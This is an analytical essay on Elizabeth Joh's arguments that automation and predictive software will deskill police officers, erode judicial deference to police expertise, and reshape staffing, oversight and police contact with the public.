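# Elizabeth Joh on automation and the deskilling of police officers

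## Joh's claim that automation will deskill the police

Deskilling is the loss of skills and knowledge after machines take over the work that required them. Sociologists have argued about it for half a century, mostly with factories and offices in mind. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks it will happen to American police officers too. She worries most about the loss of their ability to tell who is behaving suspiciously, a skill people tend to regard as central to the job.

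In *Automated Policing* (2018), Joh asked, as a thought experiment, what would happen to a profession whose members rely on their own knowledge of people and neighborhoods if robots took over surveillance, algorithms picked out suspects, and self-driving cars eliminated traffic stops. She developed the idea into a full argument in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019).

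Joh uses "automation" to mean the combination of artificial intelligence and robotics that takes over work people used to do. Many of her examples come from predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who is likely to commit it or be a victim of it. The legal background is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. An officer may briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts, not just a hunch. An arrest or a search warrant requires probable cause, a higher standard. Both standards leave much to the officer's interpretation of the scene, and courts usually defer to it.

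Laid out in order, Joh's reasoning runs like this:

1. Most patrol work is routine and has little to do with fighting crime.
2. Machines can take over routine work.
3. Software already does part of the core work too, above all the forming of suspicion.
4. People lose skills that they no longer use.

So officers will lose core skills.

Joh relies on two older studies for the claim about patrol. The criminologist David Bayley (1994) found that officers spent much of their time waiting for a dispatcher's call, an ambulance or a tow truck. The sociologist Richard Ericson (1982) made the boredom of patrol famous. Arrests are infrequent, and in a Pew survey that Joh cites, only 27 percent of officers had ever fired their gun on the job. Officers instead spend their hours driving around and dealing with traffic, accidents, quarrels, homelessness and mental illness.

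This argument confuses work that isn't crime fighting with work that is routine. Waiting for a tow truck is routine, but calming someone in a mental health crisis is not, and the absence of a crime makes it no easier for a machine. Bayley himself gives some reason to doubt that patrol is so routine. In *Learning the Skills of Policing*, he and Bittner report that officers consider every situation different and academy training irrelevant to "real" police work. On the officers' account, skill comes from handling many situations that each seem unique. If they are right, patrol is less routine than Joh's argument requires. But their account also partly supports her point about disuse, because an officer who has few encounters will not develop a skill that comes only from repeated ones.

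### What machines were doing by 2019

The evidence varies a great deal across the six police tasks Joh discusses, and it is strongest for suspicion. Many departments had adopted software that forecast where crime was likely, and dozens had at least experimented with the product of PredPol, the dominant vendor. Chicago's police used an algorithm that scored hundreds of thousands of arrestees for their risk of being involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim, and officers visited people at heightened risk to warn them. Fresno piloted a program called Beware, which used arrest reports, property records, commercial databases and social media posts to give a threat score to people whom officers were about to meet.

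Police used these tools, which directly affect whom they look at, but officers must still form much of their suspicion themselves. A forecast that burglaries cluster on a certain block can send an officer there, but it doesn't show which person there is casing a house, and on its own it supplies none of the specific facts about a person that reasonable suspicion requires. Chicago's list and the Fresno scores come closer to replacing the officer's judgment because they attach to individuals. But they summarize a person's past and connections, while an officer on the corner also looks at what the person is doing now.

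Joh's example of automated investigation is VALCRI, a system that police in Britain and Belgium were testing. It searches millions of records, pictures and videos and proposes leads about how a crime happened and who committed it. For paperwork, she cites Axon, the largest seller of police body cameras, which had announced its interest in generating reports from the recordings. Software that drafts reports has since reached police departments. Axon claimed that paperwork took up as much as two-thirds of an officer's day. Sir Ronnie Flanagan, who reviewed British policing in the 2000s, thought 25 to 30 percent was possible.

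Joh's only evidence for the automated transport of arrestees is a patent issued in 2018. It describes a driverless police car that would scan the arrestee for weapons, test him for alcohol or drugs, read him his rights and arrange a lawyer and bail. The patent shows only that somebody had the idea. Joh's case for automated traffic enforcement draws on another patent, for a self-driving police car, and on a forecast that self-driving cars in general will break fewer laws and that sensors in the road network could ticket those that still break them.

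Joh cites no police tool that automates the use of force. She reasons from military robots, which still had human operators, and from the fact that military equipment often ends up in police departments. She adds that private security firms were already renting out patrol robots for about seven dollars an hour, compared with twenty-five for a human guard. Those robots carried cameras and license plate readers, and weapons might be added later.

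Joh then groups surveillance, investigative leads, minor offenses, traffic and report writing together as work that machines do or will do, which mixes existing uses of automation with predicted ones.

### The theory she borrows

Even if automation took over all of these tasks, that would not show that officers lose skill, so Joh turns to the sociologist Harry Braverman. He argued in 1974 that employers break skilled work into routines to raise productivity. Workers who have lost their craft are cheaper and easier to control.

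Joh takes her illustration from James Bright, a Harvard professor of business administration who studied automated factories in the 1950s. A metalworker files a part by hand, using knowledge and dexterity. A machine takes over the filing, then more of the surrounding steps, and the metalworker becomes a machine operator. Automation relieves her first of manual effort and then of continuous mental effort, while her technical knowledge fades. In the 2018 essay, Joh used the more familiar case of London cab drivers, who had to memorize the city's streets to pass a test known as "The Knowledge". Phone maps have made this memorization less necessary.

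Braverman and Bright are not independent sources, because Braverman reprints passages from Bright in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. Neither of them studied the police.

Joh quotes the sociologist Sid Harring, who warned in 1981 that police work was "especially vulnerable" to automation. Harring was writing about Taylorization, the splitting of a job into simple parts under managers' control, which involved civilians as well as machines. Civilians had begun to write parking tickets and direct traffic, many of them for less pay than sworn officers. Joh treats the warning as an early sign of the trend. It can also count against her claim, since nearly forty years later she could still describe patrol as long stretches of human boredom. She answers that the scale and speed of automation have changed, and that machines now do mental as well as physical work. That may be right, but it makes the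 older factory cases a weaker guide to the new ones.

In a footnote, Joh sets aside other scholars' criticisms of Braverman as beyond the scope of her article, but they matter more than their place in a footnote suggests.

The criticism affects whether her last step holds. According to *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis* (2015), some writers attacked Braverman for underplaying workers' capacity to resist, while others defended him as subtler than his reputation. American police officers may resist deskilling, since they have strong unions. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman himself thought it too simple to claim that capitalism pushes workers steadily toward more menial labor.

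In a special issue of the journal New Proposals (2026), Satomi Mikamoto, who works in Braverman's tradition, asks what happens when AI takes over the planning of production, which Braverman had assigned to management. Similarly, where commanders used to decide which blocks to patrol, crime forecasting software that makes the choice may erode their skill before it erodes that of patrol officers.

### How far the argument holds

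Joh states her conclusion with varying confidence. In her introduction she calls deskilling "inevitable", a word she also used in the draft abstract of September 2019 but dropped from the printed one. Ten pages later she says officers are at "high risk" of it, and in the conclusion she says no one knows for sure how automation will change the workplace. Read charitably, she is sure of the direction and unsure of the details. But she calls deskilling inevitable because the police use more and more automation, and using a tool does not by itself make officers lose a skill; that depends on what they stop doing once they have it.

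One of Joh's own sources counts against her claim, because it gives patrol officers a low probability of computerization. She cites Frey and Osborne's *The future of employment* (2017) for the estimate that automation threatens nearly half of American jobs. Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of computerization for 702 occupations, labeling 70 by hand as automatable or not and using a statistical model to score the rest. In the 2013 working paper of the same title, the probability is 0.098 for patrol officers, 0.34 for detectives, and 0.84 for both security guards and parking enforcement workers. Joh reports the contrast between guards and patrol officers in a footnote, and in the main text she stresses how much the two jobs overlap.

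I would not make too much of the low score, and a reader should not either.

Frey and Osborne's model gave travel agents a 0.099 probability of automation, almost the same as patrol officers, and it predates the language models that now draft police reports. It also scores whole occupations, whereas Joh looks at individual tasks, and a job can survive automation but lose the tasks that required skill.

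The economist David Autor offers a more serious challenge in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). He argues that computers replace workers in routine tasks that programmers can codify, and so raise the value of problem-solving, adaptability and creativity. Joh cites him on whether automation causes unemployment, but his argument also applies to skill. If software writes the reports, an officer has more time for disputes and crises, and her judgment in them matters more. Whether Autor or Joh is right about the police therefore depends largely on whether anyone can codify how officers judge suspicion. The Chicago and Fresno programs were attempts to do this, but they do not show that software judged as well as an experienced officer, or that officers who used it got worse.

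One problem is that Joh uses "deskilling" for several outcomes. An officer may lose a skill she once had. The job may come to need less skill, so that recruits never acquire it. Or a city may employ fewer officers, each as capable as before. In 2018 Joh defined deskilling as something that happens to a person, who "loses abilities that were once necessary". Yet her London example is about the job. A driver who passed the test years ago may still know the streets, but a newcomer with a phone never learns them. Bright, too, was often writing about jobs. Unterberger, in *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, quotes his prediction that evaluators would in many cases rate the automated job as worth less than the old one. Joh's conclusion that automated traffic enforcement will leave "less work for human police officers" is about headcount.

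Joh does not measure any of these outcomes, and each calls for different evidence. To show that officers lose skill, a researcher would have to test the same officers before and after their department adopts a tool. A change in the job would show up in training and hiring standards, and a drop in the number of officers would show up in payroll records.

### Traffic stops in 2026

Joh's forecast is easiest to check in traffic policing. She expected that once self-driving cars were common, there would be fewer crashes and violations, and that enforcing the law against such a car might not require a human officer. This matters for police skill because officers use minor traffic violations as a lawful pretext to look for guns and drugs.

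Driverless cars are now common in some American cities. Waymo runs a commercial robotaxi service in several of them, and by the company's own count, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which fits the forecast of safer roads. But human drivers still make nearly all American car trips, so the condition Joh set has not been met.

So far, enforcement has moved in the opposite direction from Joh's prediction. Driverless cars in California used to be exempt from tickets, and KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reported that the exemption was about to end. Since July 1, 2026, under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a police officer who observes an alleged violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report it to the DMV,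 and its cars must let officers talk to a remote operator, as Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* explains. A human officer therefore still watches the road and decides whether to act, and must also learn a new procedure. Some of the new work is simpler, and the trade site Officer.com, alongside *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, featured a Nashville officer moving a Waymo that was blocking a downtown intersection.

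Joh has a point about traffic stops. An officer who cites a robotaxi has no driver to question and no license to check. If driverless cars ever make up most of the traffic, officers will get much less practice at questioning drivers and noticing when they are nervous.

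## Whether courts should still defer to police judgment

Officers often justify searching a car by telling a judge that the driver seemed nervous. Judges usually accept that assessment because of the officer's training and experience. Joh argues that courts will have to rethink this deference if machines take over the work that gives officers their experience. Her evidence comes from judges' opinions in Fourth Amendment cases, which show how courts justify deference but not how skilled officers are.

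### How deference came to rest on skill

The first American police officers were not experts. Nineteenth-century cities sent them out with little more than a weapon and a uniform, and they answered to local political machines. A 1929 study of Chicago's recruit school, which Joh cites, found that no recruit had ever failed the course. Progressive Era reformers wanted standard rules for hiring and training, and scientific methods of investigation. By the middle of the twentieth century, their professional model was dominant. But entry requirements stayed modest. In a 2013 federal survey, 84 percent of local departments asked recruits for no more than a high school diploma. Much of the expertise that courts credit must therefore come from doing the job, which automation would change.

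The Supreme Court made police expertise central to the law of street stops in Terry v. Ohio (1968). Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, saw John Terry and another man take turns walking past a store window and looking in, about a dozen times in all. A third man joined them. McFadden suspected a planned robbery, stopped the three and frisked them. The Court upheld his actions, writing that it would have been "poor police work indeed" for an officer with 30 years' experience of detecting theft in that neighborhood not to investigate.

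Later decisions built on this. In Brown v. Texas (1979) the Court described a trained officer as someone who can "perceive and articulate meaning" in conduct that looks innocent to others. Illinois v. Gates (1983) applied the same idea to probable cause, which judges should assess the way people "versed in the field of law enforcement" would. In Ornelas v. United States (1996) the Court wrote that an officer interprets the facts in light of police experience. David Sklansky, a law professor, objected that officers would now get as much deference as trial judges. United States v. Arvizu (2002) let officers draw inferences that an untrained person might miss.

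Deference is less automatic than these passages suggest. The police lost in Brown because the officers could not point to any facts that had made the man suspicious. An officer's experience counted only if he could explain what it had taught him.

Deference is also older than Terry. In *The Judicial Presumption of Police Expertise* (2017), Lvovsky, a legal historian, found that it began outside criminal procedure, and that lower courts treated the police as experts before the Supreme Court did. This complicates Joh's argument a little, because deference that has several sources may survive the loss of one. In a later article, Lvovsky adds that judges think about police expertise in two ways, and that it does not always protect the police from criticism. O'Rourke, replying to her, warns that judges who see expertise as a professional virtue will simply assume that it deserves deference. Such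 judges are unlikely to notice if officers lose that expertise.

### If a machine forms the suspicion

Joh reasons that courts defer to officers because officers have a skill that judges lack. If the suspicion comes from a machine, she argues, the officer has not used that skill, and courts have less reason to defer.

Joh's legal argument against deference can succeed even if her prediction about lost skills is wrong, although she presents it as a consequence of deskilling. A skilled officer who stops a car only because software told her to has not used her skill. An officer who has lost the skill but still acts on her own judgment is a different problem, and one that is harder for a court to detect because her testimony may not reveal it.

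The inference is also weaker where the officer still decides and the machine supplies one fact among several. In 2018 Joh expected courts to accept such judgments because reasonable suspicion and probable cause are flexible standards. The law professor Andrew Ferguson, quoted in Arcila (2014), had similarly forecast that judges would weigh predictions from predictive policing as one factor in the "totality of circumstances." Arcila suggests that people may be better off if courts leave such predictions out.

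Arvizu shows how a machine can help without replacing the officer. A sensor on a back road in Arizona alerted a Border Patrol agent to passing traffic. He drove out to look and judged for himself that the minivan was suspicious, based on its route, the timing and the behavior of the people inside.

In a 2025 Oregon case, by contrast, an immigration officer testified that a raid had followed a lead from ELITE, a program that maps possible deportation targets and scores how likely they are to be at an address. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that the officer did not know what data the recommendations came from. A human took part in that decision too, but he had not interpreted the evidence himself, so he had no judgment for a court to defer to.

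Courts may never have cared much about officers' skill. Joh quotes L. Song Richardson, a law professor, who complained in 2012 that courts defer with "no inquiry into the particular officer's training, experience, and skill." Some judges share this worry. An opinion about stops by New York's Port Authority police, reprinted in the American Judges Association's *When is Deference to Police Expertise Abdication of Judicial Responsibility?* (2016), warns that courts may be approving ethnic bias if they do not examine what the claimed expertise consists of. If Richardson is right, officers could lose their skill and still win in court, because courts weren't checking for it. That is a strong objection to Joh's argument as a forecast, but it strengthens her argument about what courts ought to do, because deference would then have even less justification.

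Craig Lerner, another law professor, took the other side in 2006, arguing that a suspicion can be reasonable even if the officer cannot explain it well. McFadden, for example, could not say exactly what had first drawn his eye to the men. But Lerner's defense works only if experience has made the hunch reliable, so it does not support an officer who lacks that experience. It might support software, whose output can also be accurate and hard to explain, if someone has measured how often the software is right.

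### McFadden in Cleveland and Schott in Texas

McFadden watched the men himself, and the Court credited his years of catching thieves in that part of Cleveland. It is much harder to say whose expertise lay behind the stop of Alek Schott in 2022.

Schott had made an overnight trip from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, where he stayed about 80 miles from the Mexican border and met a colleague before a business meeting. Tau and Burke (2025) reported in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* that federal agents knew all this and asked sheriff's deputies to stop him. The Border Patrol records license plates with a network of cameras, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents can then ask local police to pull the driver over. Tau and Burke do not report whether the algorithm or an agent first picked out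 Schott's trip.

Deputy Joel Babb said he stopped Schott for drifting between lanes. Dashcam footage showed that Schott had not drifted, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025). Deputies held him for more than an hour, brought in a drug dog, searched his truck and found nothing.

A court that deferred to Babb would be crediting the wrong person, because he had not studied Schott's travel and had no view of his own about it. He contributed knowledge of the Texas traffic code, which he said has "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for."

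The federal agents have a better claim to deference. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the program in California found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. If so, he had acquired a skill much like McFadden's, but he used it on data, away from the road. Another former official compared the program to the hunches that agents used to develop in the field. That comparison supports Joh's prediction, since agents who rely on a database have less need to develop their own hunches. The remaining candidates, the algorithm's designers, may know a great deal about software and data, but the Court's opinions give no reason to defer to that kind of knowledge, and the reporters could not find out how the system defines an odd route.

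A judge may never have to decide this question, because under Whren v. United States (1996) a traffic violation justifies a stop whatever the officer's motive. To uphold the stop, a court need only believe the deputy's account of the lane violation. The travel pattern matters once officers hold the driver longer than the ticket requires, because they then need reasonable suspicion of another crime under Rodriguez v. United States (2015).

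Officers also hide the source of the tip. Babb testified that he usually writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which conceals the agency that sent the tip. Former officials said the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden cameras. Joh expected courts to reconsider deference once machines took over police judgments, but judges cannot do so when they do not know a machine was involved.

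Such stops also happen outside Texas. Laperruque describes an October 2026 report from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that lists cases in California, Michigan and Wisconsin. The report also describes a woman who was stopped on a long road trip in September 2025. The officer said he stopped her because her driving pattern had been flagged as suspicious. Local departments may soon be able to make such stops without a federal tip. Stanley (2025), also of the ACLU, warned that Flock, which sells plate readers to police across the country, had begun to offer its own analysis of driving patterns.

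### Deference to the machine

Courts might defer to the software instead of to police. Joh wrote in 2018 that they would have to decide whether nearly automated decisions are better than, worse than, or equal to those of human officers, and she left the answer open. Capers is more hopeful, arguing in *Policing, Technology, and Doctrinal Assists* (2018) that technology, including algorithms that identify suspects, can make policing more accurate and accountable.

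Software has one advantage here, because a department can count how often the software's flags lead to evidence of a crime. For the Border Patrol program, though, the public has only scattered remarks. The former agent gave a figure of 85 percent, but an official from another sector told Tau and Burke that he knew of no successful seizure that came from plate patterns alone. Babb said after finding nothing in Schott's truck that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens." They may have been talking about different places and kinds of stop, but no court should defer to a system on evidence like this.

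Courts may defer to police technology even without evidence that it is reliable. Sinha (2024), in *The Automated Fourth Amendment*, studied state and federal opinions and found that judges do not insist on such evidence. She wants them to assess reliability whenever they decide whether a search or seizure was reasonable. Fraerman, who examined gunshot detection, facial recognition and rapid DNA machines, concludes that defendants have no meaningful way to challenge such tools under the Fourth Amendment. Richardson's complaint that courts accept officers' judgment without asking how good it is thus applies to machines too.

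In 2019 Joh wrote that no court had yet decided whether police may rely on a suspicion algorithm. That remark is now somewhat out of date, since Sinha's study covers cases in which police used technology to justify searches and seizures. But a judge can accept a tool's output without ruling on whether an algorithm's prediction about a person can provide reasonable suspicion.

Two recent rulings on police data concern whether the police may gather or search it at all. In Schmidt v. City of Norfolk, a judge ruled against drivers who argued that searching stored license plate records is illegal, though the judge also said that such surveillance could become too intrusive. Wheeler, an expert witness for the drivers, describes the case in *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*. In Chatrie v. United States, the Supreme Court held that collecting cellphone location history is a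 search, as the Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* explains. Neither ruling settles whether a flagged pattern is a good enough reason to stop someone.

Individual cases raise the question of whether courts should still defer to police judgment. In New York, software searched 1.6 billion plate records and flagged David Zayas's car as making a journey typical of a drug trafficker, according to a Forbes report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Watches Millions of Cars and Tells Cops*. Prosecutors described the car's repeated trips from Massachusetts in a court filing. Schott's lawsuit over his stop was still pending in federal court in November 2025.

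### Joh's earlier case for automation

Twelve years before she wrote about deskilling, Joh had recommended automation as a remedy for bad police judgment. *Discretionless Policing* (2007) proposed that cars transmit their speed and other data to roadside units, which would report violations automatically, and that drivers receive their tickets by mail. Joh thought this would suit six of the seven reasons police most often gave for traffic stops, and she was doubtful only about seat belts. Police departments would then make fewer stops themselves, and officers would lose their favorite pretext. She wrote that the defendants in *Whren* would have received automatic tickets for their driving, and officers who suspected them of drug offenses would have needed reasonable suspicion or probable cause of those offenses to stop them.

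Vagle, in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, cites this essay as a contrast to Joh's 2022 article on reckless automation, but the two positions are compatible because they concern different tasks. Checking a car's speed with a roadside unit only requires applying a rule, while flagging a driving pattern with software involves a judgment about who looks suspicious. The Border Patrol program is nearly the reverse of what Joh proposed in 2007, because it gives officers more reasons to stop drivers and leaves them free to use any traffic violation as the excuse.

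It remains unclear how much the officers' skill was worth. In 2007 Joh stressed that police experience also teaches officers a "perceptual shorthand" for spotting dangerous people, which can turn into an assumption that minority drivers are criminals. She says little about this in her 2019 article. If some of the skill that courts credit was stereotyping, courts had reason to defer less even before any software arrived, and officers would lose nothing of value if automation eroded that part of their skill.

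## Joh's forecasts for police staffing, oversight and contact with the public

Joh also forecasts changes for police departments and the people who deal with them. Few of these changes had begun when she wrote in 2019, so she argues largely by analogy, above all with the American military.

### Fewer soldiers, fewer officers

Military planners openly discuss how many people robots might replace. Joh quotes a 2018 report by Mick Ryan that imagines a land battlegroup in 2030 with as few as 250 to 300 soldiers and several thousand robots. She reasons that if machines can take over surveillance, car stops and paperwork, police departments may also need "many fewer" people. Alternatively, she says, numbers could hold steady while recruits need more technical training. There were already signs of that in 2018, when Joh noted that New York's police wanted to hire 100 civilian analysts with backgrounds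 in math and statistics.

The analogy is weak. Ryan's battlegroup is a projection, so Joh is deriving one forecast from another. Armies also have reasons to automate that police departments lack. A robot in combat keeps a soldier out of danger, and a country that holds back may face an enemy with robots. Joh herself describes patrol as mostly dull, and no police department is in an arms race. Even in the military, the pilots of armed drones had moved out of danger but kept their jobs.

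Joh's economic argument is stronger. After the recession of 2007, departments that faced layoffs began to see technology as a "force multiplier". More than half of local departments already had fewer than ten officers. Joh expects small agencies to keep a core of officers and administrators who mainly operate systems. Large cities may also replace people, but she expects more policing there overall because each act of policing will cost less. Residents may not notice the increase, since a sensor on a lamppost is easier to miss than an officer.

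Minimum staffing needs are a problem for the forecast about small agencies. To keep one officer on duty around the clock, a department needs more than four people working 40 hours a week. A department of eight therefore has about two officers on duty at any moment, and it can't cut much further if it still has to send someone to a fight. A town that wants to save money can already hand the work to the county sheriff without using robots.

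As of December 2026, no American department is widely known to have cut officers' posts because of automation, though a small one among the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies could have done so unnoticed. Some departments are struggling to fill the posts they have. Honolulu had 400 vacancies when it moved 100 officers from specialized roles to patrol, according to Police1's *Honolulu PD transfers 100 officers from specialized roles to patrol* (2026). Police1's *‘Beyond urgent’* (2026) reports that Syracuse dropped its rule that officers must live in the city and tried to keep officers who were close to retirement.

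Vacancies make it easy to shrink a police force without layoffs. St. Paul's proposed 2027 budget would eliminate vacant positions, according to *St. Paul Budget Proposal Cuts Vacant Police Positions, Raises Demotion Concerns* (2026). If automation ever reduces the number of officers, it may well happen this way, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from ordinary budget cuts.

Joh's prediction of more policing looks better so far. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that Oceanside, California, is adding two drones after a pilot program halved response times for the most urgent calls. That is only one program in a mid-sized city, but the license plate cameras that led to stops like Alek Schott's also fit the prediction, because they record far more cars than officers could watch.

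### What police unions can bargain over

Joh imagines a city that buys robots in order to employ fewer officers, and a union that objects. The legal precedents she cites involve private companies. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain in good faith over conditions of employment, and the labor board has applied this duty to new technology. In 1973, the board came very close to treating deskilling as a subject for bargaining when it found that the Columbia Tribune's publisher had committed unfair labor practices after a change in production that might "require lesser skills" and so justify lower pay.

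But the act does not cover state and local governments as employers. State laws govern bargaining by city police and vary widely. Some states require cities to negotiate with police unions, while North Carolina treats contracts between them as void. How much say officers get over automation will therefore depend on where they work.

Joh's police examples are mostly about body cameras. In Boston, the patrolmen's association asked a state judge in 2016 to halt a pilot program, and the judge refused. In Chicago, an administrative law judge found that the department had violated state labor law by expanding its use of body cameras without negotiating with the city's largest police union. The Chicago ruling shows that a union can force a department to negotiate. Neither case is much of a guide to a fight over robots, because a body camera records an officer's work rather than doing it.

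A dispute in San Diego comes closer to Joh's forecast. The police chief, Scott Wahl, said in October 2026 that AI could speed up report writing, and the officers' union answered that the city should fund staffing first (Aarons 2026, *San Diego Police Department explores AI for report writing and training*). The union treated software and officers as competing for the same budget, which is the conflict Joh predicted.

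### Whether a human in the loop helps

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in or must approve an automated system's decisions or actions. The military debate is about whether a machine may kill without such approval. Joh expects a similar debate about the police, and she doubts that approval guarantees much. The operator may not perceive all the information the machine uses, or may not react as fast, and so may be unable to tell when it has made an error.

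Joh attributes this worry to military researchers, but the passage she quotes makes a different point. Robert Work and Shawn Brimley write there that people will keep an advantage for some time in situations that are ambiguous or call for judgment, and that machines suit simple tasks and tasks where reaction time is critical. Speed also matters much less to a detective, who has days to check a possible match from facial recognition, than to a soldier under fire.

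Detroit's police had that time and still arrested the wrong man. *Reckless Automation in Policing* (Joh, 2022) describes their arrest of Robert Williams for the theft of $3,800 worth of watches. A state police examiner had searched a database of 49 million photos for a match to a still from the store's video. A store employee then picked Williams out of a photo lineup drawn from the results. Officers handcuffed him in front of his wife and daughter and held him overnight.

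So several people were involved, and none of them caught the error in time. The employee's choice was a poor check on the match, though it looked like independent confirmation, because software that searches millions of faces for a close match will tend to return people who resemble the thief, and a witness can easily make the same mistake. Nobody needed technical knowledge to see the problem. When detectives showed Williams the still, he asked whether they thought all black men looked alike. People trusted the match, which supports Joh's doubts about human oversight, though for a simpler reason than hers.

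The cost of police work is also an unplanned form of oversight. Following one car for a month takes a team of officers, so a department does it only with good reason. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in United States v. Jones (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, that cheap tracking escapes the limits that scarce police resources and public hostility impose. Joh extends this argument to whole cities with built-in sensors and automatic tickets.

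This is the most convincing of her forecasts, because it requires only cheap machines and would hold even if no officer lost a skill or a job. But a department as short-staffed as Honolulu's cannot stop every driver whom software flags. Scarce resources will still limit street stops and arrests, though they will do little to limit recording or mailed tickets.

Joh may also discount public hostility too early. Her own 2022 article cites a count of sixteen American jurisdictions that had passed laws to oversee police surveillance technology. Roebuck (2026) reports in *Flock cuts 28% of its workforce, plans new safeguards against misuse* that Flock, a plate reader company that has faced privacy concerns and questions about misuse, said in December 2026 that it would launch a product with stronger guardrails.

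### New tools as experiments on communities

In 2018 Joh predicted that automated decisions would come first to the neighborhoods that already had the most police. She contrasted Midtown Manhattan with Brownsville, a poor part of Brooklyn. Her prediction held in Chicago, where a majority of black men in their twenties had one of the city's risk scores. That result is almost inevitable when a program starts from arrest records.

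As a remedy, Joh proposes in her 2022 article that police departments think of a new automated tool as an experiment on the community where they try it out. The Los Angeles police used similar language when they referred to the time officers spent at a predicted crime location as "dosage". She calls much current practice reckless in the criminal law sense, meaning that departments consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

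The ethical rules come from the Belmont Report. A national commission wrote it after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers denied black men treatment for syphilis. The report requires respect for persons, which in practice means informed consent. Researchers must also weigh risks against benefits, and they must not place the burdens of research on people just because they are easy to use. Joh wants police departments to ask the same questions, without having to follow the detailed rules of research review boards.

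Consent is the hardest of these to carry over, because a resident can't opt out of a camera on her street the way a patient can decline a drug trial. Joh speaks of community consent or input, which would probably mean a public hearing or a council vote. But a majority may readily approve a tool that mostly affects a minority.

Weighing risks against benefits works better. Under that approach, Chicago's police would have had to show that the scores were reliable before sending officers to people's homes. The city's inspector general called the scores unreliable in 2020, after the department had dropped the program.

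Joh draws on the ethics of experiments but not their method, which is a missed opportunity. The 2022 article does not discuss deskilling, but a trial would also help to settle whether police tools deskill officers. A department could give a tool to some officers but not others, and later compare their judgment.

### Less contact with residents

Joh's last forecast is that officers and residents will have fewer ordinary dealings with each other as machines take over police tasks, a change she calls the "desocialization" of the police. She fears in particular for community policing, which is built on regular contact and cooperation. It arose partly in response to the unrest of the 1960s, when officers in the professional model drove from one call to the next and kept their distance from the public. Community policing also needs a lot of people, and by 2000 a federal program had funded more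 than 100,000 officer positions to support it.

Joh argues that officers meet the public through the dull tasks that machines would take over. An officer who directs traffic or helps after a crash talks to people who would never come to a community meeting. She is responding to the hopeful view that automating these tasks will give officers more time to meet people.

She adds that decisions guided by machines look opaque. She cites research showing that people judge the police more by whether the process seemed fair than by whether they escaped a ticket, and an officer who doesn't know why the software chose a car can hardly explain the stop. Her evidence on public attitudes is thinner, coming from a survey about uses of software such as financial scoring and résumé screening, none of which a clear majority thought fair. Respondents were not asked to choose between software and their local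 police, and some might prefer the software.

The claim that contact builds trust is easier to test. Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand (2019) tested it in New Haven, Connecticut, in *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy*. They surveyed 2,013 residents in 1,852 households and randomly chose half the households for an unannounced visit from a uniformed officer. The officer explained that nobody was in trouble, talked for about ten minutes and left a card with a cell phone number.

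Officers reached 412 of the 1,007 people they tried to visit. Three days later, the visit had improved their attitudes toward the police by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still clearly positive after 21 days. The initial improvement was about 11 points among black residents and 6 among white residents, and the effect was largest among people who had thought worst of the police.

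The experiment supports Joh's premise that contact matters, but it also supports the optimists' view. These officers had trained for the visits and came only to talk. Such contact doesn't depend on crashes or parking tickets, so a department whose officers had time to spare could schedule more of it. But there may not be enough officers. New Haven had regular walking beats until a shortage of officers undermined them.

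Larger programs have done less well. Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime*, ran coordinated trials in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. The police introduced community meetings and other community policing practices in randomly chosen areas with about 9 million people, and the researchers then surveyed 18,382 residents and 874 officers. Trust in the police did not improve at any of the six sites, and crime did not fall. The police followed the plans unevenly, did not substantially increase foot patrols anywhere, and often lacked the means to act on what residents told them.

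This result is compatible with the one from New Haven. Peyton and colleagues estimated the effect on people who had talked to an officer, whereas Blair and colleagues measured whole areas, where many residents had not. The six countries are also poorer than the United States, and their police face different problems.

But the 43 earlier trials that Blair and colleagues reviewed, most of them from the United States, Britain and Australia, also had inconsistent results. Of eleven estimates of how a greater police presence affected people's views of the police, five were positive, four showed no effect and two were mixed. A city that loses some patrols to automation may therefore lose less trust than Joh fears.

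The effects of contact depend heavily on what happens during it. The review *Police stops to reduce crime* found that pedestrian stops deter crime but appear to worsen attitudes toward the police among the people stopped. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reported a trial in several American cities in which officers given intensive training in fair treatment behaved more respectfully and made fewer arrests, and residents perceived less police harassment and violence. This suggests that fair treatment is a skill officers can learn and, if Joh is right that skills fade with disuse, could also lose.

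Traffic stops are the most common way Americans meet the police, but they are a weak argument for preserving that contact. Joh accepted this in 2018, when she imagined that self-driving cars would end the majority of the most volatile and violent encounters. *Autonomous Vehicles and Police De-Escalation* (Woods, 2019) cites her essay and adds that sensors could keep a driver from ramming an officer, and that the police may no longer need to check licenses or test for alcohol if nobody is driving.

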